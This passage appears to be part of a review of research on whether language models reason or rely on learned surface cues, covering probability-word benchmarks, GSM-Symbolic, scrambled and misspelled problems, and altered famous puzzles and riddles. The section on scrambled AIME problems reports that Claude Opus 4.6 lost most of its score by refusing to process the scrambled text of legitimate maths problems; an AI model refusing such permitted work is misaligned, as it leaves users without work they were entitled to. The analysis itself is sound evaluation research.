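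All 36 tests of hints were significant, unsurprisingly, because the strong hint for the conjunction problems gives away the answer. The null hypothesis is that hints make no difference to a genuine reasoner, but they make a difference to almost anyone who sometimes gets the answer wrong. A hint also adds information about the task, so it isn't a surface feature. The hint results are therefore the table's weakest evidence about token bias, even though they are its most consistent.

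The comparison between the two hints is more interesting:

| Model, without solved examples | Gain from weak hint | Gain from strong hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32 points | 36 points |
| Mistral Large | 67 points | 64 points |
| Llama 2 70B | 13 points | 62 points |

For GPT-4o and Mistral Large, naming the fallacy helped about as much as explaining it and revealing the answer. Evidently, either these models had the relevant rule available but did not apply it, or they read the options differently until the hint identified the type of question. Llama 2 70B mostly needed explicit instructions.

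### Probability words in models of 2026

In a July 2026 study of probability words, Hasan and colleagues put some of the same questions to newer models. "Savir will probably be at the party" implies that he might be there, but "Savir might be at the party" doesn't imply that he probably will be. Similarly, "A is probable" and "B is probable" don't together imply that "A and B" is probable, because two independent events with a 60% chance each have only a 36% chance of both happening.

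The benchmark has 14,320 English prompts built from fifteen templates, eleven with valid inferences and four with invalid ones. The prompts vary in the activity they describe and in the names they use, which come from seven nationality groups or are the letters X and Y. Each question appears in five forms, and each form has a negated version, as with "Is it true that…?" and "Is it false that…?". Most of the 29 models tested were open-weight, many of them small, from families including Gemma, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. The closed models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini.

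Negating a question reverses its answer in the researchers' key. "Yes" is therefore correct for valid inferences in plain questions and for invalid inferences in negated ones, and "no" is correct for the other two combinations. This allows them to separate two kinds of error:

answer bias = accuracy where "yes" is correct − accuracy where "no" is correct

polarity sensitivity = accuracy on plain questions − accuracy on negated questions

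Each accuracy is the simple average of the scores on two of the four combinations. Opus 4.7, for example, scored 0.892 on valid plain questions, 0.762 on valid negated ones, 0.870 on invalid plain ones and 0.248 on invalid negated ones. Its accuracy is (0.892 + 0.248)/2 = 0.570 where "yes" is correct and (0.762 + 0.870)/2 = 0.816 where "no" is correct. Its answer bias is −0.25, a lean towards "no", and its polarity sensitivity is 0.38. Its competence floor is the lower of the two accuracies, 0.570.

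Names made little difference. For 23 of the 29 models, no nationality's names changed accuracy by more than 4.7 points compared with the letters, and men's and women's names differed by 0.6 points on average. Changing the party to a meeting or a celebration typically changed accuracy by about 3 points. This suggests that an ordinary name has little effect when nothing else about the problem changes. It is consistent with the 2024 results on celebrities, because Savir and Ashwin lack the associations that Taylor Swift has.

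The form of the question mattered far more. Averaged over all models, accuracy on plain questions stayed between 68% and 71% in all five forms. On negated questions, it ranged from 58% for "Is it false that…?" to 29% for "Does it not follow that…?". In a separate comparison, the researchers wrote the same negation either as a prefix ("Is it incorrect that…?") or with the word "not" ("Is it not correct that…?"). Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% with the prefix and 17.5% with "not", and Opus 4.7 scored 78.1% and 20.8%.

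Interpretation is a problem here too, because "Is it not correct that Savir might be there?" can invite agreement, like "It's correct, isn't it?". Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest that it confuses the models. But a confused model should score near 50%, and Sonnet scored 17.5%. Its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5% when the prefix became "not", as one would expect if it usually treated the question as an invitation to agree. Scored on that reading, it would get about 82.5%.

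A second problem is that the answer key treats the conclusion of an invalid inference as false. Suppose the premise is that Savir might be at the party, and the question is "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The key marks yes as correct because the inference from "might" to "probably" is invalid. But an invalid inference can have a true conclusion. The premise leaves open whether his attendance is probable, so a careful reader who has to choose between yes and no could well say no. Asking "Is it invalid to conclude that…?" avoids the problem, because the correct answer to that question is yes.

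Imagine a reader who makes no logical mistakes, says yes only to what the premises establish, and hears "Does it not follow that…?" as an invitation to agree. If the fifteen templates are equally common, the benchmark would give this reader the scores in the second column:

| Question form (plain and negated together) | Imagined reader | Gemma 4 31B | Opus 4.7 | Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
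| true / false | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| correct / incorrect | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| probable / not probable | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| valid / invalid to conclude | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| follows / does not follow | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, fits this pattern almost exactly. The imagined reader would also have a competence floor of only 0.6, lower than Gemma's 0.675. The match depends on taking "Is it not probable that…?" literally, which is a somewhat convenient assumption. The match still makes a low floor poor evidence that a strong model can't follow the logic, though it doesn't prove that Gemma reasons as the imagined reader does. Opus 4.7 fits less well, and its score of 0.84 on the cleanest form means it made some real mistakes.

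Hasan and colleagues argue that negation isn't the main source of the answer biases they found. This seems right for the weaker models. Even on plain questions, only ten of the 29 models score above 0.5 on both valid and invalid inferences, and Qwen3 0.6B rejects just 3% of the invalid ones. But negation matters a great deal for some of the best models. Counting only plain questions raises the floor from 0.57 to 0.87 for Opus 4.7 and from 0.675 to 0.977 for Gemma 4 31B, though it barely changes the floor for Sonnet 4.6, which stays at about 0.65.

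Some of Sonnet's errors come from a change of story similar to those in the 2024 experiments. The researchers tested the invalid inference about two probable events with two stories. In the first, Savir and Ashwin will each probably be at the party, and Sonnet correctly refused 96.5% of the time to conclude that both will probably be there. In the second, Savir will probably attend an event and will probably give a presentation, and Sonnet refused only 56.5% of the time to conclude that he will probably do both. Qwen3 14B's rate of correct refusals fell from 100% on the first story to 4% on the second. Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B were nearly perfect on both.

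The two versions have the same form, and Hasan and colleagues treat them as logically identical, but background knowledge matters in the second because people usually attend the events at which they present. If Savir's presentation is at the event, the chance that he does both is the chance that he presents, which is probable according to the question. A model that uses this background knowledge will answer yes for a good reason, so the second version doesn't reliably test whether it can apply the rule.

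The other limitation is that the researchers turned off chain of thought wherever they could and scored only the first word of the answer. This matters because *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* found that models without an active chain of thought did worst on reworded probability problems. Results can also depend on what the experimenter asks for. Hasan and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills asked GPT-5 for numerical probabilities on conjunction fallacy problems and found its judgments internally coherent.

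## Names, numbers and spelling in mathematics problems

Several of the logic experiments ended in a dispute over what the question meant. Such disputes are less likely in school arithmetic, because each problem normally has a single numerical answer. A program can also change the names and numbers in a problem thousands of times. In *GSM-Symbolic*, the best-known test of this kind, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) rewrote 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems. They tested 25 models, most of them small. The newest were OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They hypothesised that the models were replicating reasoning steps from their training data and not reasoning for themselves.

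### One template, fifty problems

The researchers turned each problem into a template, with variables in place of the names and numbers, a range for each number, and conditions that keep the answer sensible (a whole number of children, for example). They then filled in every template 50 times, which gave them 50 new tests of 100 problems each. One template concerns toys. In simplified wording, it goes like this:

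*[Name] has x building blocks, y stuffed animals and z stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to T toys. How many balls are in the tube?*

The answer is T − (x + y + z). Here are the original numbers and one new instance, with numbers from the ranges in the published template:

| | x | y | z | T | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 14 |
| New instance | 45 | 60 | 72 | 287 | 110 |

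Each prompt contained eight solved examples before the question, and the model wrote out its steps. The table shows some of the results as percentages. The figure after ± is the standard deviation of the 50 scores. The last column is for a version with an irrelevant clause, discussed below.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 ± 1.8 | 77.4 |
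| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 ± 1.9 | 63.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 ± 3.4 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 ± 3.0 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 ± 2.9 | 18.6 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 ± 3.6 | 11.2 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed names and numbers separately. Changing only the names left the models' scores close to their original level. Changing only the numbers lowered the scores more and spread them out more, and changing both had the largest effect. The paper shows these results in charts, so the order of the effects is clearer than their sizes. The small effect of names fits what Hasan and colleagues later found with probability words, where ordinary names made little difference.

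In a third kind of test, the researchers added conditions that do affect the answer, such as a discount on large phone bills. Adding two conditions lowered Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy to 44.8% and GPT-4o's to 88.0%. The extra conditions make the problems harder, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of surface features.

### How much was chance

Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores on the 50 new tests were about 15 points apart, and Mirzadeh and colleagues found it striking that the scores varied at all when only names and numbers had changed. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov disagreed in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), a post in the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They pointed out that a fixed success rate also produces a spread. If a model has probability p of solving each of N problems, independently, the standard deviation of its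 total is

√(N × p × (1 − p))

For Phi-3.5-mini, with N = 100 and p = 0.821, the binomial standard error is 3.8 points. The highest and lowest of 50 such scores would typically be about 17 points apart, slightly more than the actual spread.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reply, in a revised version of their paper, that a fixed success rate is the wrong model of someone who understands the problems. A pupil who can do 82 of the templates and can't do the other 18 should score 82 every time, apart from the occasional slip. They have a point. Phi-3.5-mini's standard deviation of 3.4 is far closer to the 3.8 expected from a fixed success rate than to zero, so its success on a template often depends on the particular names and numbers. That makes the model unreliable. If it is also biased, it should do worse on the new problems than on the published ones.

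That prediction is harder to test than it looks. The original paper compared the 50 new scores with the original score as if the original score were exact, although it comes from just 100 questions. By that comparison, Phi-3.5-mini's loss of 5.9 points is about 12 standard errors. If the original test is instead one more draw from the same distribution as the new ones, Phi-3.5-mini's score on it is only 1.7 standard deviations above the model's average on the new tests, which is not so rare. This second method gives 2.6 standard deviations for Gemma 2 9B, 3.3 for Phi-2 and almost exactly zero for GPT-4o.

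Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately and found that three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new problems (Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and Phi-2), while Llama 3 8B did significantly better. The results for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B probably come from a copying error in the original paper. Its table lists the same score on the new problems, 25.6%, for Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version, although they scored 50% and 33% on the original problems. The two Llama 3 8B models also have identical entries.

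Their test also doesn't account for the templates that the original and new problems share. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open-weight models and used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty. Performance changed significantly in eight models, compared with about one expected by chance. Gemma 7B, which had appeared to lose 24 points, was not one of the eight. So there was a real effect in some models, but not the general decline that the original paper described.

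### Larger numbers

The published template for the toy problem allows 85 to 200 bouncy balls, but the original problem has 14, so the template can't generate it. Ivanova and colleagues suspected that the larger numbers had made the arithmetic harder. They gave two models plain sums such as 147 + 562, fitted a curve relating accuracy to the number of digits and carries, and used it to predict performance on the toy problem's three calculations. For Phi-3.5-mini, the predicted chance of getting all three right was 82.1% with the published ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points that the model lost. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. The models' tokenizers also differ, with Phi-3.5-mini's using one token per digit and Llama 3's using a single token for any number of up to three digits.

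The Phi estimate is probably too high. It implies the model fails 13% of the time on three easy sums with small numbers, yet the model solved 88% of the original problems. One template also can't show what happened in the other 99.

Długosz and colleagues looked at the whole set. They found that the numbers in the new problems were systematically larger, which contradicts the original paper's statement that their range did not increase significantly. At the point where the two sets differ most, the share of numbers below a given size differs by 12 percentage points. To measure the load on a model, they added up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in a question, which roughly counts digits. The original toy problem has a load of

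log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62 ≈ 5.1

and the new instance above has 7.7. A higher load went with lower accuracy in four of the eight affected models. When the researchers allowed for load, the difference between original and new problems was no longer significant in four of the eight (three of those same models and one other). Losing significance isn't the same as disappearing, because adding a related variable also makes the estimate less precise. But when models wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to a computer, the effect of large numbers stopped being significant for all eight.

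Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation for the drop in two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, except patterns learned in training. Arithmetic errors seem to explain only part of Gemma's drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked the equations Gemma wrote while solving problems and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. At four equations per problem, that difference would lower its score by about two points, but its score fell by eight. Still, the drop in both models was significant only with the original prompt, not when the solved examples were worded differently. A learned link to the original problems should depend less on the prompt's wording, and Długosz and colleagues concede that some of the models may be extremely sensitive to format.

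Some small models from 2024 still lose several points, partly because the arithmetic is harder. Some numbers may also be easier for a model because they were common in its training data.

A newer model loses much less accuracy. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems. With a chain of thought, its accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the altered versions. It got only the original right in 18 pairs and only the altered version right in five. An exact McNemar test on those counts gives p ≈ 0.011, but this overstates the evidence because the 1,000 pairs come from only about 100 original problems.

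Arithmetic errors don't explain this loss. When Haiku wrote a program and a computer ran it, the drop was slightly larger, at 1.7 points, with 31 pairs broken and 14 fixed. In one of the templates that caused trouble, a man with 40 cannoli and twice as much corn buys 60 more cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". This could mean 40 fewer than the 60 he just bought, which gives a total of 200, or 40 fewer than the 100 he now has, which gives 240. Haiku almost always got the original version right, but its programs failed on nine of 11 altered versions. It may have seen the original with its solution and so known which reading the answer key used.

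### Clauses that do nothing

The last column of the results table has by far the largest drops. For this test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In their main example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

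This result holds up statistically. When Ivanova and colleagues repeated their tests on it, all 25 models did significantly worse. The researchers also report that models tend to turn statements into operations, so they multiply when a problem mentions a discount, whatever the context. This pattern is better evidence of a learned cue than a drop in accuracy, because it predicts the wrong answer as well as the failure. Giving the stronger models eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant clause, did not restore their accuracy, although some weaker models improved a lot.

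People seldom mention irrelevant facts in a maths problem, so a solver might reasonably assume that an irrelevant clause is there for a purpose. The published examples differ in how reasonable that assumption is. In one, Liam buys school supplies, and the question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The answer is $291. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, which is last year's total and clearly wrong. Another asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. Two OpenAI models left out the donated items, but the "if" suggests doing so, and I doubt every careful adult would ignore the clause.

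*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this objection in March 2026. Apple had not released its problems with added clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable clauses in the same style. With all of them included, accuracy dropped about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then classified 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant. On those, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero.

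The post concludes that the 2024 findings no longer describe the best models. But the version of GPT-4o it tested was current in 2024 and also passed the filtered test, which suggests that the choice of clauses, rather than two years of progress, removed the effect.

It is harder to tell whether the filter removed clauses that were ambiguous or merely tempting to use. It rejected a clause saying that the items were on sale "last month" for €12 each. If the question is about today's price, a careful reader can ignore that, much as Liam can ignore last year's prices. The filter kept a clause saying that four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls, which would tempt few people to subtract. The two models that judged the clauses also disagreed often, with GPT-5.5 keeping 12% and Opus 4.6 keeping 36%. Testing the rejected clauses on people would help settle this. If most people also subtracted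 the small kiwis, the models' answers would reflect a reasonable reading of an odd question.

### Scrambled problems

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 transformations to the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, without changing the numbers or answers. One puts "not not" before adjectives, and another replaces terms with their opposites and supplies a glossary. Others reverse the order of the words, interleave two problems letter by letter, or write the text in a zigzag across a grid. For every transformation except the double negatives, the prompt explained the rule and told the model to decode the problem before solving it.

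GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Among the open-weight models, Qwen3-30B lost 47% and Nemotron-7B 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but that figure is almost no evidence about its mathematical ability, because most of the loss came from its refusals to process the scrambled text. It may have refused because its safety training taught it to treat such text as an attempt to get around its rules.

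All the models did fairly well when the transformation kept words whole. The large drops in accuracy came when it split words into separate characters, and Qwen3 scored zero on some of those tasks. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from the decoding or its after-effects.

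Unscrambling a problem may well make models worse at solving it afterwards. Answers that reached a limit of 32,000 tokens counted as failures, and a model that spends thousands of tokens unscrambling a grid has fewer left for the problem. In a separate experiment, the open-weight models did worse on a normal problem when they had to solve several unrelated ones first. Asking models only to write out the decoded problem would show how often they failed to read it correctly.

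The good scores also need careful interpretation, because a model that follows the instructions first reconstructs the original problem. Its chain of thought then contains the familiar wording, and it could still recall a memorised answer.

### Misspellings

Ordinary typing errors are a milder form of this damage. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one character in 10% of the words in each question, either by hitting a neighbouring key ("expkains") or by swapping two letters ("meltde"). For comparison, they inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know". On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% with clean text, 70.6% with neighbouring-key errors and 56.9% with swapped letters. With fillers it scored 84.0%, so adding obviously uninformative words did almost no harm.

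More surprisingly, reasoning made GPT-5.4 more fragile. These are average scores, in per cent, over GSM8K and three tests of reading and common sense:

| Model | Clean | Wrong keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |

Wrong-key typos lowered GPT-5.4's average score across the four tests by 14.7 points with reasoning and 9.3 points without. A long chain of thought is therefore not a general remedy for bad spelling. Only one of the four tests is mathematical, though, so the averages don't show that reasoning makes the model worse at misspelled maths problems.

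Typing errors in the mathematics test, GSM8K, may change the problem as well as its spelling. Zhu and colleagues report that damaged numbers dominate the failures on this test. A reader can tell from the context that "meltde" should be "melted", but usually nothing in the problem reveals that 58 has become 85. The altered problem then has a different right answer, so a model that solves it correctly will be marked wrong.

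The researchers attribute the lost accuracy to misspellings breaking words into unfamiliar tokens. "Melted" may be a single token, while "meltde" is split into pieces that rarely occur together. They found that these pieces receive a disproportionate share of the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. In an experiment on four open-weight models, they restored the attention pattern, the tokens' internal representations, or both to their values from the clean text. Restoring both recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three of the models. Restoring attention alone made all four perform worse, significantly so in three.

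The paper's test of whether the fragments or the extra length did the harm is less convincing. On 500 GSM8K problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.4% with clean text, 66.2% with ordinary padding words, 64.2% with wrong keys and 68.2% with swapped letters. Swapped letters did less harm than padding, even though they broke up many more words. In the paper's main results, the same model at the same rate of misspelling scored only 42.0% with swapped letters, a gap far too large to be noise. A regression on 4,160 examples does support the explanation that fragments do the harm, since answers were more likely to go from right to wrong when the words were more fragmented.

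### When a change of wording is also a change of tokens

A tokenizer can represent the same word with different tokens, so text that looks the same to a reader can give the model different inputs. *Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which one tokenizer can represent either as a single token or as "un", "bel" and "ievable". Many words also have one token for use after a space and another for use without one.

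To test whether it matters that the same word can be written in different tokens, Ayoobi and colleagues put brackets around some words in news articles and asked open-weight models to replace them. In more than 11,000 attempts, models sometimes produced the same word again in different tokens. The researchers call these "phantom edits" and suggest that the model has made a replacement at the level of tokens. When they blocked the alternative tokens, models often did produce a different word. The task involves no mathematics, and a phantom edit could simply be a failed replacement that used different tokens by chance. But the result does show that the visible text doesn't fully describe what a model works with.

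Failure on a misspelled word is weaker evidence of a learned association than failure on a substituted word. If a model solves the horses puzzle but fails it with "bunnies", a learned link between "horses" and the solution is the most likely explanation, because the model can read both words. If it fails with "hroses", the misspelling may have removed the cue, but it may also have kept the model from reading the word. A model solving the puzzle from scratch, without ever having seen it, could fail for the second reason.

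Misspellings also reveal little about whether a learned association raises or lowers accuracy. Damaged text lowers accuracy on nearly everything, so a drop would be expected with or without such an association. Replacing one readable word with another allows a more specific prediction, including that accuracy will rise. Jiang and colleagues predicted a rise when unknown singers replaced famous ones.

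Replacing a name or number can change a problem's tokens in unintended ways, even if the problem stays readable. A rare name may split into several tokens while a common one takes only one, and for some models a three-digit number takes more tokens than a two-digit one. To control for this, an experimenter can choose replacements with the same number of tokens and roughly the same frequency in ordinary text. Misspellings can also serve as a controlled test if the experimenter misspells "horses" and "bunnies" to the same degree and checks whether the performance gap between the two versions shrinks.

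## Altered versions of famous puzzles

Replacing "horses" with "bunnies" leaves the answer at seven, so a model that had memorised "seven" could still get the new puzzle right. Memorisation is easier to detect when a small change to a famous puzzle makes the famous answer wrong. The question still looks like the original, so a model that relies on the resemblance will give the original answer.

A famous puzzle and its altered version form a contrast set like those of Gardner and colleagues, except that the training data probably contains many copies of the original, often with the solution, and few or none of the altered version.

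### Monty Hall with a golden sheep

In the Monty Hall problem, a game show has a car behind one of three doors and a sheep (traditionally a goat) behind each of the others. The contestant picks a door. The host, who knows what is behind each door, opens one of the other two to reveal a sheep, then offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching wins the car two times in three, because it wins whenever the first choice was a sheep.

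*Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) includes a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the contestant wants one of the two sheep more than the car. This "golden sheep" belongs to a billionaire who will pay a great deal to get it back. The contestant can recognise it, but the host can't tell the two sheep apart. The contestant picks a door, and the host opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both do. The host reveals the ordinary sheep. Should the contestant switch?

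There are three equally likely first choices:

| Behind the first door | Chance | What the host does | Chance of this case and an ordinary sheep appearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | Has to show the ordinary sheep | 1/3 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | Has to show the golden sheep | 0 |
| Car | 1/3 | Shows either sheep, with equal chance | 1/6 |

The ordinary sheep therefore appears with probability 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, and

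P(first door has the golden sheep, given that the ordinary one appeared) = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

So the contestant should stay. Switching wins the golden sheep only one time in three.

The doors and the host work just as they do in the original, so switching still finds the car two times in three, which is why switching is now a mistake. A model that knew the argument for switching, and not only the word "switch", would need just one more step to solve the new version. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, the same researchers gave this problem to 16 model configurations and report that several answered "switch". Random guessing among the three options (switch, don't switch, or no difference) would also produce "switch" about a third of the time, so this problem can illustrate the mechanism, but measuring it would take many problems of this kind.

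### Disguised puzzles and altered puzzles

A disguised puzzle has new wording but the same answer. In one well-known puzzle, passengers board a fully booked plane and the first sits in a random seat. Each later passenger takes their assigned seat if it's free and a random one if it isn't. The last passenger has a 1/2 chance of getting their own seat. Avena and colleagues replace the passengers with dogs and the seats with kennels, which leaves the answer unchanged. They also disguise the Linda problem by asking whether a dog called Hercules is more likely to be bad, or bad but well groomed.

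An altered puzzle has nearly the same wording as a famous puzzle but a different answer, while a disguised puzzle is reworded and keeps the famous answer. A model that depends on recognising famous problems should fail on both. It fails on the disguised puzzle because it doesn't recognise it, and it could give any wrong answer. It fails on the altered puzzle because it does recognise it and gives the famous answer. Further rewording should therefore make a disguised puzzle harder for such a model and an altered one easier.

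The dice study compared classic paradoxes with modified versions. The models were almost perfect on the classics, except for Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group can reverse when the groups are combined. On the modified versions, their performance fell by more than 20% on average. The researchers describe the modified problems as having the same structure as the originals, but their discussion of the result includes the golden sheep problem, where the answer is reversed. The average therefore seems to include both problems the models failed to recognise and problems they got wrong because they recognised the original. It shows that the models depended on the familiar versions, but doesn't separate these two causes.

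The same study also compared eight pairs of configurations, with and without chain of thought. On 50 textbook exercises, average accuracy was 0.96 and chain of thought made little difference. On 20 counterintuitive problems, including the golden sheep and the kennels, average accuracy was 0.59. Chain of thought generally helped on these problems, except with Mistral Large 3, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored highest at 0.84.

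The two sets contain different problems, and some of the counterintuitive ones are simply hard, so the gap between 0.96 and 0.59 doesn't measure token bias. At least one of the counterintuitive problems also has a debatable answer. A thief takes two plants at random from 51 petunias and 50 orchids, and Bob sees that one of the two is a petunia. The answer key gives the chance that both are petunias as 0.5. That is right if Bob saw one particular plant, because the other then comes from the remaining 50 petunias and 50 orchids. But if he learned only that at least one was a petunia, 1,275 of the 3,825 possible pairs are two petunias, so the answer is 1/3.

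The researchers also tested the models with a wrong suggestion added to the prompt. Relative to the models' earlier scores, accuracy fell by an average of 11% when the suggestion was a bare wrong answer, 7% when it included an argument written by the researchers, and 34% when the argument came from another model's earlier attempt. Chain of thought did not clearly protect against these suggestions, so its benefit on the counterintuitive problems does not extend to every kind of misleading prompt.

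### Phantom recall

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) is a larger collection, with 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles, made by changing constraints, numbers or other details, often to make the question trivial. In one variant, the task is to find how many pours it takes to measure four litres when one of the jugs already holds exactly four, so the answer is zero. "Phantom recall" is the paper's term for reproducing a stored solution that no longer fits.

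They tested six closed models and five open ones, all from 2025 or earlier. They describe accuracy on the original puzzles as near-perfect for the best models. These are the closed models' scores on the variants:

| Model | Correct out of 149 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89 | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81 | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 46.3% |
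| GPT-4o | 44 | 29.5% |

Among the open models, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.7%, well above GPT-4o despite being a small model. The other four scored between 22.1% and 32.2%.

The abstract claims that models do significantly worse than humans on the variants, but the paper gives no scores for people solving them. The figures it labels "human" are marks that three human graders gave the models' answers. Many of the variants are so simple that people would probably do well on them.

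Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also present three of their comparisons as "thinking" against "non-thinking", but each compares two different models, which may differ in more than reasoning. o3 correctly answered 48 variants that GPT-4o got wrong, while GPT-4o correctly answered only three that o3 got wrong, a difference far too large to be chance. For Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the corresponding counts were 37 and 25, a difference that could be chance (McNemar z ≈ 1.5). Even the o3 result rests on variants of just 25 original puzzles.

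Some of the lost accuracy may also come from the answer key. In one puzzle, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of armed shooters, and a room of lions that haven't eaten in three years. The lions are the safe choice because they have starved to death. The variant changes three years to three days, and the key's answer becomes the fire, apparently because the variant mentions a fireplace. In another puzzle, a dog crosses a river without getting any fur wet because the river is frozen. The variant says that the day is hot, and the key's answer becomes that the dog is bald. This new answer is also a trick, so the variant tests more than whether a model notices the change.

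The models' explanations are more revealing than their scores. On the lion puzzle, all three closed models with answers printed in the paper chose the lions, on the grounds that lions would be dead, or at least very weak, after three days without food. This is false, and was probably a justification for an answer the models already had.

To classify such errors, the researchers divided 50 chains of thought from the open models into steps, and each step into a premise and a conclusion. This gives five categories:

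- a sound step, with a correct premise and a valid conclusion
- a deductive failure, with a correct premise and a wrong conclusion
- a compounded failure, with both wrong
- fortuitous correctness, with a wrong premise and a correct conclusion
- a declarative statement, which only restates something

Depending on the model, 46% to 51% of the steps were sound. Deductive and compounded failures together made up 25% to 35%. The most common faults in premises were insufficient evidence and unsupported assumptions, followed by misrepresenting the clues, which accounted for 18% to 22%. GPT-4o classified the steps and agreed with human annotators only 71% of the time, so small differences between categories mean little. None of the categories records whether the final answer matched the famous puzzle's answer, which would be the most direct measure of phantom recall.

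The researchers tried to remedy this with a stricter prompt. Its instructions were to read the problem twice, list the given information, solve it step by step and check the result, without using memorised solutions, unstated assumptions or "standard" interpretations the puzzle doesn't state. All five open models improved, with gains ranging from 4.7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 (seven more puzzles) to 10.1 for InternLM (15 more). Qwen's score rose from 49.7% to 56.4%, but the other four models still got more than 60% of the puzzles wrong. The researchers refined the prompt by trial and error on benchmark problems, and if these included the 149 variants, the gains may be smaller on new puzzles.

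### Riddles without a trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 popular riddles and tested both models and people. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation. The researchers call this a "riddle riddle", a question that looks like a riddle but should be taken literally.

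Nine models each answered all 60 questions ten times, with a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether each answer was right and whether it relied on a trick, such as wordplay or an unusual reading. It agreed well with a human coder on a sample of 240. The researchers had planned to accept only one answer per question but found that some questions had other valid answers. For example, a cowboy could arrive just after midnight on Sunday and leave that morning. The main analysis accepted these alternatives, and the results were similar without them.

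The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% of them right and 50.5% of the real ones. The table shows results for six of the models, in per cent. The models' trick-seeking figures are regression estimates. The last column shows how many of the 30 real riddles the model could complete almost word for word from the first 40% of the text.

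| | Real riddles right | Altered riddles right | Trick-seeking on altered riddles | Riddles recited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 3.4 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 37.3 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 36.0 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 63.3 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 77.8 | 43 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | 11.6 | – |

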